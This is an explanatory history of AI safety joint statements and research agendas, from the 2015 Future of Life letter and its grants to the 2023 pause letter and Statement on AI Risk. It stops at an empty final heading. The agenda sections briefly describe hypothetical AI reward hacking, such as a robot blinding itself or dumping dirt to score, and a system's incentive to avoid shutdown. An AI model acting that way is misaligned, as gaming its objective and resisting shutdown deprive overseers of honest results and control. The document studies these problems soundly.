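# Consensus statements and shared research agendas in AI safety

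## What these documents are and how an effect on research could be shown

Since 2015, computer scientists and AI safety researchers have issued a series of joint texts about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. AI safety research means work on making advanced AI systems behave as intended and on preventing severe harm from them. The shortest of the texts is one sentence with hundreds of signatures; the longest runs to more than 150 pages. The main ones, by date:

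- January 2015: the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), an open letter from a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology.
- May 2023: the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence about extinction, from another non-profit.
- May 2024: *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a paper in the journal *Science* by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024).
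- January 2025 and February 2026: the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of evidence that governments set in motion at a 2023 summit in Britain. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition.
- 2025 and July 2026: *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), and its successor by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), both from scientific meetings in Singapore.

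### Two research communities

Academic machine learning research is done at universities and published mainly at peer-reviewed conferences. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR cover machine learning in general, and ACL covers language. Universities give heavy weight to papers accepted there when hiring. Public science agencies fund much of the research.

AI safety researchers built their field mostly outside academia. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, which itself depends on one of the field's main donors, traces modern work on alignment (making AI act according to human values) to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago. A few established academics took up the subject, including the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who founded a centre for it at Berkeley. Until quite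 recently, most other academics dismissed it as "very fringe", in the words of David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal. People who wanted to work on it went to companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI, or to non-profits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research.

Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and researchers who expected human-level AI within a few years did not want to wait. Many posted their results on preprint servers, on the web forum LessWrong or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons such researchers gave him for skipping academic venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write a machine learning paper, and they were too busy. US federal agencies had little interest in funding alignment research, so most organisations turned to donors with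 ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. The best known of these donors, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into the area since January 2024, by Transformer's count.

Some of that money went to universities, and the two groups were never clearly separate. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes the safety side as an "epistemic community", a network with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, whose members are in industry, policy organisations and academia.

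Safety researchers and academics differed more in their vocabulary than in the problems they studied. Safety researchers wrote about scheming (an AI hiding its aims from its developers) or corrigibility (whether a system lets people correct it or shut it down), while academics wrote about robustness and adversarial attacks. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mainly peer-reviewed papers, found by November 2023 with search terms such as "safe", "robust" and "align". The largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data, a topic that few people on the Alignment Forum would have called AI safety. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used a much narrower definition. It counted only work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and put the robustness of narrower systems in a separate class. A count of "safety papers" therefore can't be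 interpreted unless its author says which definition it uses.

### Four kinds of document

A consensus statement is a short text that people endorse by signing, usually without having helped to write it. Signing takes minutes, though the organisers of the 2023 sentence confirmed each name by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. Statements can therefore gain signatures quickly. The 2015 letter began with just over 70, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) from CSER, a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, and the institute's page now shows 11,251. A signature is good evidence that someone was willing to be seen agreeing, but poor evidence of what that person does at work.

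Co-authoring a joint paper means endorsing more than signing a short statement does. The *Science* paper has 25 authors, who put their names to a whole argument, including claims that many colleagues would dispute, such as the call for large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Someone who accepts the general worry could sign a sentence about it and still refuse to co-author the paper.

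A scientific assessment summarises existing evidence for decision-makers and does not recommend policy. One example, the *International AI Safety Report*, takes more than 30 writers months of work. Outside specialists review the early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to senior scientists, companies, civil society groups and a panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Being listed as a contributor shows that someone worked on the report, but it implies less endorsement than a signature would. The writers have full discretion over the text, and the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or the governments behind it.

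A research-priority document, or research agenda, lists the problems its authors think researchers and funders should work on. A committee of eight drafted the first Singapore Consensus from the *International AI Safety Report* and more than a dozen existing agendas, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Over 100 participants from 11 countries discussed the draft in April 2025, and the committee revised it over several rounds of written and spoken comments. Contributors spoke for themselves, not their employers. The 2015 letter fits two categories of document, since its organisers attached a list of research problems to a text for people to sign.

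Some of the same people worked on several of these documents. Six of the eight members of the 2025 Singapore committee, including Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, had co-written the *Science* paper the year before. The five documents are therefore not independent agreements, and if research did shift, it will be hard to credit one of them over another.

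### Two hypotheses

The behaviour hypothesis, as it can be called, is that the documents changed what academics do. If so, university researchers would have started publishing on topics they had not worked on before, agencies would have funded those topics, conferences would have opened tracks for them, and departments would have advertised posts in them. Academics would also have written papers with new co-authors from safety non-profits.

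According to the legitimacy hypothesis, the documents changed research little but gave legitimacy to a concern, a field or a group of experts, meaning that people accepted it as serious and entitled to be heard. If so, the evidence should be in government papers, company policies and campaign material that cite the documents.

Some of the stated aims concern legitimacy and others concern behaviour. The Center for AI Safety wanted its sentence to open up discussion and to create common knowledge that a growing number of experts took severe risks seriously. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. A professor who privately fears losing control of AI, but expects colleagues to find the idea embarrassing, may keep quiet. Speaking up becomes easier once eminent people have signed a public statement and the professor knows that colleagues have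 seen it. This is an effect on legitimacy, though it could also change what the professor studies. The *Science* paper aims directly at behaviour, stating that the problems it lists "must become central to our field".

Legitimacy can also change what researchers do indirectly, through funding. An official who would once have struggled to defend a grant programme on loss of control can now point to a list of prize-winning scientists. The programme publishes a call, academics who need grants apply, and the grants pay for doctoral students who stay with the topic. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues hope their 2026 agenda will inform research funding.

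One early case looks like an effect on research. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) announced the first open letter on 11 January 2015. Four days later, Elon Musk gave $10 million for grants to fund the research it called for, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. But Musk had signed the letter and had attended the Puerto Rico conference it came from, held the week before. The letter may have prompted the gift, or the conference may have led to both, in which case the letter mainly served to explain the gift to the public.

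Money does influence what academics study. Transformer quotes Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, two researchers who study the inner workings of language models, on why their colleagues turned to one fashionable branch of that work: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Their explanation doesn't mention joint statements. Money can also change how researchers label their work more than it changes the work itself. A group that has worked on robustness for ten years can call it AI safety in its next application, and a count of papers would then show growth in AI safety research even though the group's work had changed little.

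### The problem of cause

A document had an effect on research if the research would have gone differently without it. This is very hard to know for documents from 2023 and later. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, six months before the *Statement on AI Risk*. During 2023, capable language models with downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), such as Meta's Llama 2, spread through universities. Academics who couldn't access the internals of companies' models could now examine those of a good model, or retrain it, on their own machines. That alone might have led to many more safety papers.

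Other things were happening around the same time. The statement came two months after an open letter, signed by Musk and others, that called for a pause in AI development, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023). The safety field had received large private donations in 2022. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found that the number of academic papers had already been rising since 2016, and suspected that the spread of deep learning was part of the reason.

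The statements may also be a result of scientists' concern rather than its cause. ChatGPT worried many scientists, and its release could have led to both more signatures and more papers.

### Four tests

No single test settles this, but four of them together narrow the possibilities.

The first and easiest test is timing, which is better at ruling out a document as a cause than at confirming it. Research takes time, so any effect would lag the document. NeurIPS closed its 2023 submissions in mid-May, about two weeks before the statement, so the statement cannot have prompted any paper at that December's meeting. A project begun in response could have reached ICLR in May 2024, but would have had less than four months before the submission deadline. Silva and Oduro date the sharpest upturn in safety's share of papers to between 2023 and 2024, which is equally consistent with an effect of the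 statement or of ChatGPT.

Topic match is a test of whether research grew in the areas the documents called for. Silva and Oduro found that only 28 of 2,182 safety papers had control, scheming, dangerous-capability evaluations or biological risk as their main subject, although these topics are close to the 2023 concern about extinction. Interpretability, attacks on models and alignment training made up 72%, and such work nearly requires a downloadable model. These counts are somewhat uncertain because each paper received one main label based on its title and abstract. A match can also be misleading, since academics were studying interpretability and robustness, two of the priorities in the *Science* paper, long before 2024. The Singapore drafters built their list from existing agendas, so a match may only show that they followed the literature.

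The most direct sign that a document influenced research is an explicit citation in a paper, a call for proposals or a job advertisement. Many papers open with a sentence on why AI risk is important, and a citation there is weak evidence because it takes almost no effort to add and may have been added after the work was done. A funder's call that names a document and then asks for work on the problems in it is much stronger evidence. The absence of a citation tells us less than its presence, because a document can influence research by making a subject respectable, and people rarely cite documents for that.

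The last test is to compare safety research with a field that the documents did not promote. The natural choice is AI ethics research, which deals with harms that AI does to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions. It shares the big conferences with safety research and had the same new models to study from 2022 on. If both fields grew alike, the general boom in AI would be enough to explain the growth. The two fields are also fairly separate. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined papers from twelve conferences and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within one field or the other.

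Ethics is still an imperfect control. The *Science* paper also calls for funding for ethical use and lists methods against bias, and the first *International AI Safety Report* covered bias and privacy, though the second dropped them. The boundary between the fields also depends on who is counting. Silva and Oduro, for example, defined most work on social bias in language models as ethics. A more serious problem is that ChatGPT may not have helped both fields equally. A chatbot that refuses some requests, but that users can trick into granting them, is an obvious subject for a safety paper. Safety research could have grown more than ethics research for that reason alone, even if no one had issued a statement.

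## The 2015 open letter on research priorities and the grants that followed

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, then less than a year old, brought AI researchers from universities and companies to San Juan, Puerto Rico, for a long weekend with economists, lawyers and ethicists. The aim, according to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), was to find research directions that would help people gain the benefits of AI and avoid its pitfalls. The organisers kept journalists out, and nobody could repeat a talk or remark without the speaker's permission. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, the institute and CSER, shared the cost, as Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) noted in *The future of artificial intelligence*. An open letter circulated at the meeting, according to the Future of Humanity Institute (2015), Bostrom's research centre at Oxford. The organisers published it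 about a week later.

### A letter that was easy to sign

Several of the first signatories that CSER listed held senior positions in mainstream AI. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scientific societies, and Eric Horvitz directed research at Microsoft. All three founders of DeepMind signed, as did Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The Future of Life Institute's list of prominent signatories also includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three pioneers of deep learning who later disagreed in public about whether AI could cause human extinction.

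Researchers with different views of AI could all sign the letter because it was so mild. The signatories recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They mentioned the possible end of disease and poverty, and "potential pitfalls" that they did not name. The word "risk" does not occur in the letter. The signatories also did not ask anyone to slow down, which is the main difference from the pause letter of March 2023. Someone who thought superintelligence was a fantasy could agree with every sentence, so the signatures are very weak evidence of how many researchers feared a catastrophe.

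The Future of Life Institute was blunter in its call for grant proposals than in the letter. The call, which the institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* reproduces, opens by citing the letter, then describes the creation of human-level AI as potentially the biggest event in human history, and possibly the last. Priority would go to research that could keep AI safe even if its abilities came to far exceed current ones. The signatures had therefore lent support to a programme with a stronger premise than the letter's.

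### The attached agenda

Stuart Russell, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, then a researcher at Oxford, wrote the research agenda that came with the letter, using comments from people at the Puerto Rico meeting. In the short-term part, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark suggested work for several disciplines. Economists could forecast which jobs AI would automate. Lawyers could study who is liable when a self-driving car crashes, or whether a ban on autonomous weapons would be enforceable. For computer scientists, they divided the problem of robustness into four:

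- Verification: how to prove that a system meets its formal specification ("Did I build the system right?").
- Validity: how to avoid bad behaviour from a system that does meet its specification ("Did I build the right system?").
- Security: how to stop unauthorised people from manipulating the system.
- Control: how to let people correct a system after it has started to operate ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?").

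Software engineers already used most of these terms. A verification proof has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". The proof can be correct and the system can still do harm if φ is false in the real world or ψ is the wrong requirement. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" illustrates a wrong requirement with a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up. The requirement should have been about how clean the floor is.

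The long-term part is about AI that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks. The authors did not argue that such AI was likely. They argued that few people could be confident the probability was negligible, and that a modest investment in research was justified in the same way as home insurance. They then went through the same four headings again, with harder problems:

- Under verification, they asked how to check a system that rewrites itself. Gödel's incompleteness theorem gets in the way here, because a formal system can't straightforwardly prove that a similar successor is reliable.
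- Under validity, they asked how a machine could learn human values, for instance by inferring people's preferences from their behaviour.
- Under security, they proposed containers for systems that nobody could yet trust.
- Under control, they noted that a system pursuing almost any task has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it could not then finish the task.

The repeated headings connected two groups that often used different words for similar problems. A computer scientist who verified aircraft software could recognise the short-term problems and then see the long-term ones described as an extension of them, with work from Yudkowsky's institute cited alongside work on control theory. The agenda also put privacy and inequality alongside loss of control, a combination that became less common once safety and ethics had split into separate fields. The authors mention that people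 had nonetheless called the agenda "anti-AI", a description they "vigorously contest".

### The money

Musk gave the letter's signatures as his reason for donating $10 million. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, quotes him as saying that leading AI researchers thought AI safety was important and that he agreed with them. This is direct evidence that the letter mattered, though it comes from a press release by the organisation that received the money. Musk was already interested in the subject, since the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER advisor Elon Musk funds $10M research programme* (2015) describes him as an adviser to the centre. The letter may have affected the timing and size of the gift more than it affected his concern about the subject.

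The institute offered about $6 million in a first round, with initial proposals due by 1 March, less than seven weeks after the donation. Nearly 300 applicants responded. On 1 July the institute announced grants totalling about $7 million for 37 projects. That total is consistent with $6 million from Musk plus the $1,186,000 that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) added because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. The institute's later page on the programme gives a total of $6.5 million, without explaining the difference. The institute planned to spend the other $4 million of Musk's gift on whichever areas proved most promising.

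The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a research centre on AI policy, according to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) describes it as a £1 million grant to Bostrom's existing institute and CSER. Grants to computer scientists were much smaller. The institute's pages give these recommended sums, among others:

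- Stuart Russell at Berkeley: $342,727 for *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning*, on how AI systems could infer what people want.
- Percy Liang at Stanford: $255,160 for *Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness*.
- Thomas Dietterich at Oregon State: $200,000 for work on detecting and explaining anomalies, as Kumar (2016) reported in *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*.
- Paul Christiano, a graduate student at Berkeley: $50,000 for *Counterfactual Human Oversight*, on systems that act as a human operator would have told them to.

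### Did the grants change anyone's research?

Open Philanthropy reviewed the projects about a year and a half after they began. It was not a neutral judge, because it had paid for part of the programme. Many of the judgements also came from Dewey, who had co-written the agenda and helped run the grants competition, and who by then worked at Open Philanthropy. The review was still fairly critical. The reviewers thought four projects were especially likely to help the field grow, and that nine more were promising and would probably not have happened without the grants. Eight grants had gone to people or organisations in the effective altruism community who were somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway. The reviewers had also become more worried about proposals that were nominally about safety but continued research the applicants would have done anyway. They held most of these views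 with low confidence.

By the institute's count, the programme had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers, and grantees had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. That is a lot of papers for such a small field, but the count doesn't distinguish new work from relabelled work.

The review also contains the best evidence that the letter influenced a public funder. The reviewers understood that Hector Munoz-Avila, a programme director at the US National Science Foundation, contacted Russell partly because of the letter. Russell then argued for including language similar to the institute's in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. The reviewers also suspected a link to a programme on explainable AI at DARPA, the US military's research agency, but had no information about the cause. DARPA had more to spend than the institute. It gave eight professors at Oregon State alone $6.5 million for explainable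 AI, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Research aims to make artificial intelligence explain itself* (2017), roughly as much as the institute's 37 projects received together.

Russell, one of three grantees whose later work is easy to follow, stayed in safety research and founded his centre at Berkeley, but the grant did not pay for the centre. When he was planning it, Open Philanthropy listed about $340,000 from the institute among his existing funds and understood that he would not go ahead without substantial new money. He had been publishing on how to infer preferences from behaviour since 1998, long before the grant.

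Christiano also stayed in the field, and in *Funding for alignment research* (2017) he himself offered about $120,000 to independent researchers. He was already working in the field before the letter, though, since the 2015 agenda cited a 2014 paper he wrote with Yudkowsky and others.

Dietterich is a better test, because he had made his career in mainstream machine learning. He devoted his presidential address at AAAI's February 2016 conference to robust AI, and spoke on the same theme in China and at a White House workshop that year. He at least took the subject to audiences that Yudkowsky's institute would have struggled to reach. It is less clear whether his own research changed, since anomaly detection was already an established topic.

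All three had signed the letter, and people who were already interested were the most likely to apply. Some grants only kept existing work going. According to *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015), a $49,310 grant paid for another year of AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI. Well-known people are also easier to trace than grantees who went back to an earlier subject.

The application process narrowed the group further. Finalists heard that requests under $100,000 had a better chance, and many funded projects received around $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected a single graduate student to cost. Some applicants from leading universities with strong proposals dropped out between rounds, and Open Philanthropy thought the small sums might be one reason deep learning was under-represented. So the programme may have missed the academics whose change of direction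 would have been most informative. Comparing the weakest successful applicants with those who narrowly failed would be a fairer test, but the rejected proposals are confidential.

### An agenda without signatures

In June 2016, six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published an agenda without any signature campaign. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, by which they meant unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

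- Negative side effects: the robot might knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking: if its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: it should throw out sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, although it can't ask people about every object.
- Safe exploration: it should experiment with ways of mopping without ever putting a wet mop in a power socket.
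- Distributional shift: what it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory, and it should behave sensibly there too.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" reviewed earlier work on each problem it covered and proposed experiments. It deliberately left out superintelligence, arguing that extreme scenarios were unnecessary and could make the discussion too speculative. It also treated economics, law and fairness, which the 2015 agenda had included or touched on, as related topics outside its scope.

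The paper became very influential. Roytburg and Miller credit it with turning the concerns of Bostrom and Yudkowsky into a technical research programme, and trace later work on alignment, control and interpretability back to it. They probably give it too much credit for interpretability, since Amodei and colleagues listed transparency only as a neighbouring topic. But "reward hacking" and "scalable oversight" are still standard terms. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) also presents many of its own research directions as approaches to the priorities in the 2015 agenda.

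Researchers therefore seem willing to take up well-defined problems without a list of signatures. The people the 2015 signatures demonstrably reached were a donor and a funding agency official, who had to decide whether the subject deserved money. Amodei and colleagues also had a substitute for signatures, because Google's name gave the paper some authority.

But the comparison is imperfect. Amodei had sat on the panel that reviewed the 2015 grant proposals. Two of the co-authors, Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had signed the letter and received grants, and Christiano's grant supported his work on the paper. Karnofsky (2016), in a note also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described four of the six authors as friends and technical advisers of Open Philanthropy. The paper might have looked different, or come later, without the events of 2015.

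The institute held another conference in January 2017, at Asilomar in California, which produced 23 principles on AI research, ethics and longer-term issues. The organisers kept only principles that at least 90% of participants supported. These were mostly norms of conduct and gave researchers much less to work on than the 2015 agenda had.

The letter, the research agenda and Musk's $10 million all arrived within a few weeks in January 2015. An academic who read the letter could pick a problem from the attached list and apply by 1 March for a grant to work on it. Of all the joint statements, this one therefore had the best chance of changing research directly, but nobody can say how much it would have achieved without the money.

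## The 2023 Statement on AI Risk

The Future of Life Institute had kept its 2015 letter mild enough for almost any AI researcher to sign, but its March 2023 open letter made specific demands. It called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which made no demands on anyone in particular. Leaders of OpenAI and Google who had rejected the pause signed the Statement.

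### The pause letter

The institute's staff wrote the pause letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The other signatories first learned of the text when the institute asked them to sign it. The writers asked, in dramatic terms, whether humanity should develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023). The proposed pause was narrower than this language suggests, because it would have applied only to the few companies able to train very large models. Other AI research could have continued.

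The letter had more than 1,800 signatures by 31 March and over 50,000 within two months. Some early signatures were fake. Someone had shared the text on social media before the planned publication, and pranksters added the names of people who had never signed. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* noted that no pause had followed by the end of May.

The letter had failed if its signers mainly wanted a pause. For *Why They're Worried*, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), asked some of the signers what they had wanted. They emailed the first hundred signers with public email addresses, plus nearly every early signer at MIT, because emails from their own MIT addresses were sure to reach those inboxes. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions. They spoke to 21 signers in person, and others filled in a questionnaire.

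Almost none of these people had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and nobody the students interviewed was confident that it would happen. Some wanted a pause, but several thought it was the wrong step. In a shorter version for Communications of the ACM, the students wrote that many "neither anticipated nor advocated for a pause". A large majority also did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes the institute had warned of. One signer had not read the whole letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" and signed anyway. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong.

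They signed to draw attention to a concern they did share, that companies were developing AI too fast. Some wanted to reach the companies themselves. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave "some cover to companies for being cautious": a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to its competitors, but its managers could now point to a thousand experts who had asked for caution. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach regulators, and others wanted to reach the public. When Struckman and Kupiec asked what worried them, most talked about misinformation, people's attachment to chatbots, job losses and the power of a few large companies. Only a few were most worried about existential risk, which in this debate mostly means human extinction. One of them, James Koppel, a software researcher, argued that even a 1% chance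 of extinction was reason enough not to build more powerful AI.

The sample has serious limits, which the students acknowledge. Only about a quarter of the people they emailed replied. Signers with reservations may have been more eager to explain themselves than those who simply agreed, which would make the group look more divided than it was. MIT is over-represented. The institute had personally approached many of the early signers, whose answers are therefore weak evidence about the tens of thousands who added their names later. The students did the work for a university course, without peer review, and the interviewees approved how the paper presented them. It would be unwise to conclude that, for example, 80% of all signers didn't want a pause. But Struckman and Kupiec found more than a handful of clear cases, enough to show that a signature does not imply agreement with the text.

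### Researchers who had not agreed to be cited

The institute's letter also drew on the authority of people who had not signed it. It cited 12 pieces of research, and four of the researchers behind them objected, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender had co-written "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Mitchell said the institute had treated "a lot of questionable ideas as a given", and that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4.

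The three also issued a joint reply with their co-author Angelina McMillan-Major, quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They agreed with some of the institute's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, attributes AI's harms to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". On that view, regulators should address companies' present conduct, including transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

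Another critic, Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, shared the institute's concern about catastrophe but disagreed about where it would come from. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), which Dori-Hacohen co-wrote, argues that AI doesn't have to become superintelligent to make extinction more likely, because existing systems can make other dangers worse, for example by influencing people's decisions about climate change or nuclear war.

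Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that a citation only meant that the cited work supported one sentence. Academic papers normally follow that rule, but an open letter persuades partly through the names attached to it, and few readers will carefully distinguish signatories from people cited in the footnotes. *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) argues that the details of the dispute mattered less than the "nascent, identity-based conflict" it revealed between those most concerned about AI's existing harms and those most concerned about its future risks.

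Dan Hendrycks, another of the cited researchers, defended the letter. He directed the Center for AI Safety, and the statement he organised two months later contained no citations or policy proposals that people could dispute.

### Twenty-two words

The Center for AI Safety published the Statement on AI Risk on 30 May 2023. The signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" ought to be a global priority, alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as nuclear war and pandemics.

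Hendrycks kept the statement to 22 words to unite experts who disagreed about which risks were most likely or what to do about them, according to *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). Hendrycks said a list of 30 possible interventions would have diluted the message. *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (Meyer, 2023) quotes another reason, that with a longer text "people might object to small details". Vardi's reaction to the pause letter shows that this was a real problem.

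The organisers first shared the sentence with a few well-known experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak more freely about AI's dangers. From there it reached several large AI companies, where some employees signed. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by the day of publication. Because the organisers confirmed each name, false signatures of the kind that had appeared on the pause letter were much less likely. The signers included:

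- Company leaders: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, along with Microsoft's chief technology officer and chief scientific officer.
- Academics in AI: Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Dawn Song of Berkeley, Andrew Barto, who helped to found reinforcement learning, and professors at Chinese universities.
- People from other fields: the cryptographer Martin Hellman, the climate writer Bill McKibben, the legal scholar Laurence Tribe and the former Estonian president Kersti Kaljulaid.

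No leader of Meta signed, as the Center for AI Safety pointed out in its press release. The best-known absentee was Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta. Elon Musk, the most famous signer of the pause letter, did not sign either.

LeCun's absence is informative because he had signed the much milder 2015 letter. Someone who thought AI could not cause extinction could hardly call that risk a global priority. The Statement's signatures are therefore better evidence of concern about catastrophe than those of 2015. But they don't show how likely the signers thought a catastrophe was, since a researcher could sign whether they put the chance at one in a thousand or one in two.

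### Making the worry public

The Center for AI Safety wanted the Statement to make severe risks easier to discuss and to create common knowledge of how many experts worried about them. Hendrycks called it a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their worries only in private, and thought that even people in AI wrongly believed there were just "a handful of doomers". David Krueger, who helped promote the Statement, told the Associated Press that colleagues used to mock his concerns (*Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction, experts say in new warning*, KSL). He thought scientists hesitated to speak up partly because they did not want to sound as if they thought AI was conscious or magical.

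A small example shows how a list of names could help. Suppose ten researchers in the same department all privately worry that AI could cause a catastrophe, but each believes the other nine find the idea silly. Each would raise the worry at a seminar if at least three colleagues seemed to share it. None seem to, so nobody speaks, and the silence reinforces everyone's mistaken belief.

An organiser now collects signatures privately and publishes four of the ten names at once. The six researchers who did not sign each see four worried colleagues, and the four signers each see three. All ten have reached their threshold, so any of them may bring up the subject at the next seminar, although nobody has changed their mind about AI. A list of two names would have left everyone below their threshold, since the other eight would have seen only two worried colleagues and each signer only one. This is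 one reason for an organiser to gather many names before publishing any.

Making the list public also matters because it makes the signatories' concern common knowledge. Everyone can see the names and knows that the others have seen them too. If the organiser had instead told each researcher separately that four colleagues were worried, each would know this but not whether the others had been told. Anyone thinking of speaking up might still expect an awkward silence, because each colleague who privately agreed could believe that the rest of the room did not.

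The example assumes that all ten researchers worry. If only the four signers did, the list would look the same, and people in the department might overestimate how many of their colleagues were worried. A list of names gives only the minimum number of people who agree, so polls that reuse the Statement's wording are better suited to measuring the share. The example also relies on the organisers' account of what scientists thought in private, and the organisers had an obvious interest in believing that many people secretly agreed with them.

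The most prominent signers could already speak about AI risk fairly easily before the Statement was published on 30 May. Hinton had been giving interviews since leaving Google. Altman had told a US Senate subcommittee two weeks earlier that AI could go "quite wrong", and Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had all met President Biden that month to discuss regulation. The Statement probably mattered more to people with less secure positions. The signers include several assistant professors at American universities, such as Jaime Fernández Fisac at Princeton and Diyi Yang at Stanford, who would usually still have a tenure decision ahead of them. Their signing suggests that they did not expect it to ruin their careers. But ChatGPT and Hinton's departure may already have made the subject respectable, in which case the signatures reflected a change that had mostly happened before the Statement.

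None of these aims is about research. Unlike the 2015 letter, the Statement came with no list of research problems and no grants, and even readers who fully agreed with it would not have learned from it what to study. Hendrycks hoped that it would lead to more thought about policies that could reduce the risks. A lack of new research afterwards would therefore not by itself mean that the Statement had failed to achieve its aims, though it would count against any claim that the Statement changed what academics do.

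### What the sentence leaves open

Critics objected that a sentence this short hides disagreement. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that the signatories did not say what the risks were, how severe they thought them, how to reduce them or who should be responsible for doing so. The signatories had different dangers in mind. Krueger stressed AI systems that get out of control. Phillip Isola of MIT, who signed both texts, had told Struckman and Kupiec that he was "most worried about the weaponization of this technology" by countries in an arms race. Barto, who also signed both, told them about systems that pursue a badly specified objective and about propagandists who use AI to manipulate politics. These problems call for quite different remedies, since an arms treaty might help with Isola's worry but would do nothing for a badly specified objective.

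Hendrycks replied that the Statement was supposed to bring together people who disagreed about the details. This is a good reply when people use the signatures only to show that many experts are concerned, but not when they use them to support a more specific claim. The Center for AI Safety did that on the first day, when it headed its press release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". The signatories had compared priorities, not the size of the risks. Someone might well think nuclear war far more likely than extinction from AI, yet want the world to give both the same kind of attention because almost nobody is working to prevent the latter.

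### Whether company leaders gained from it

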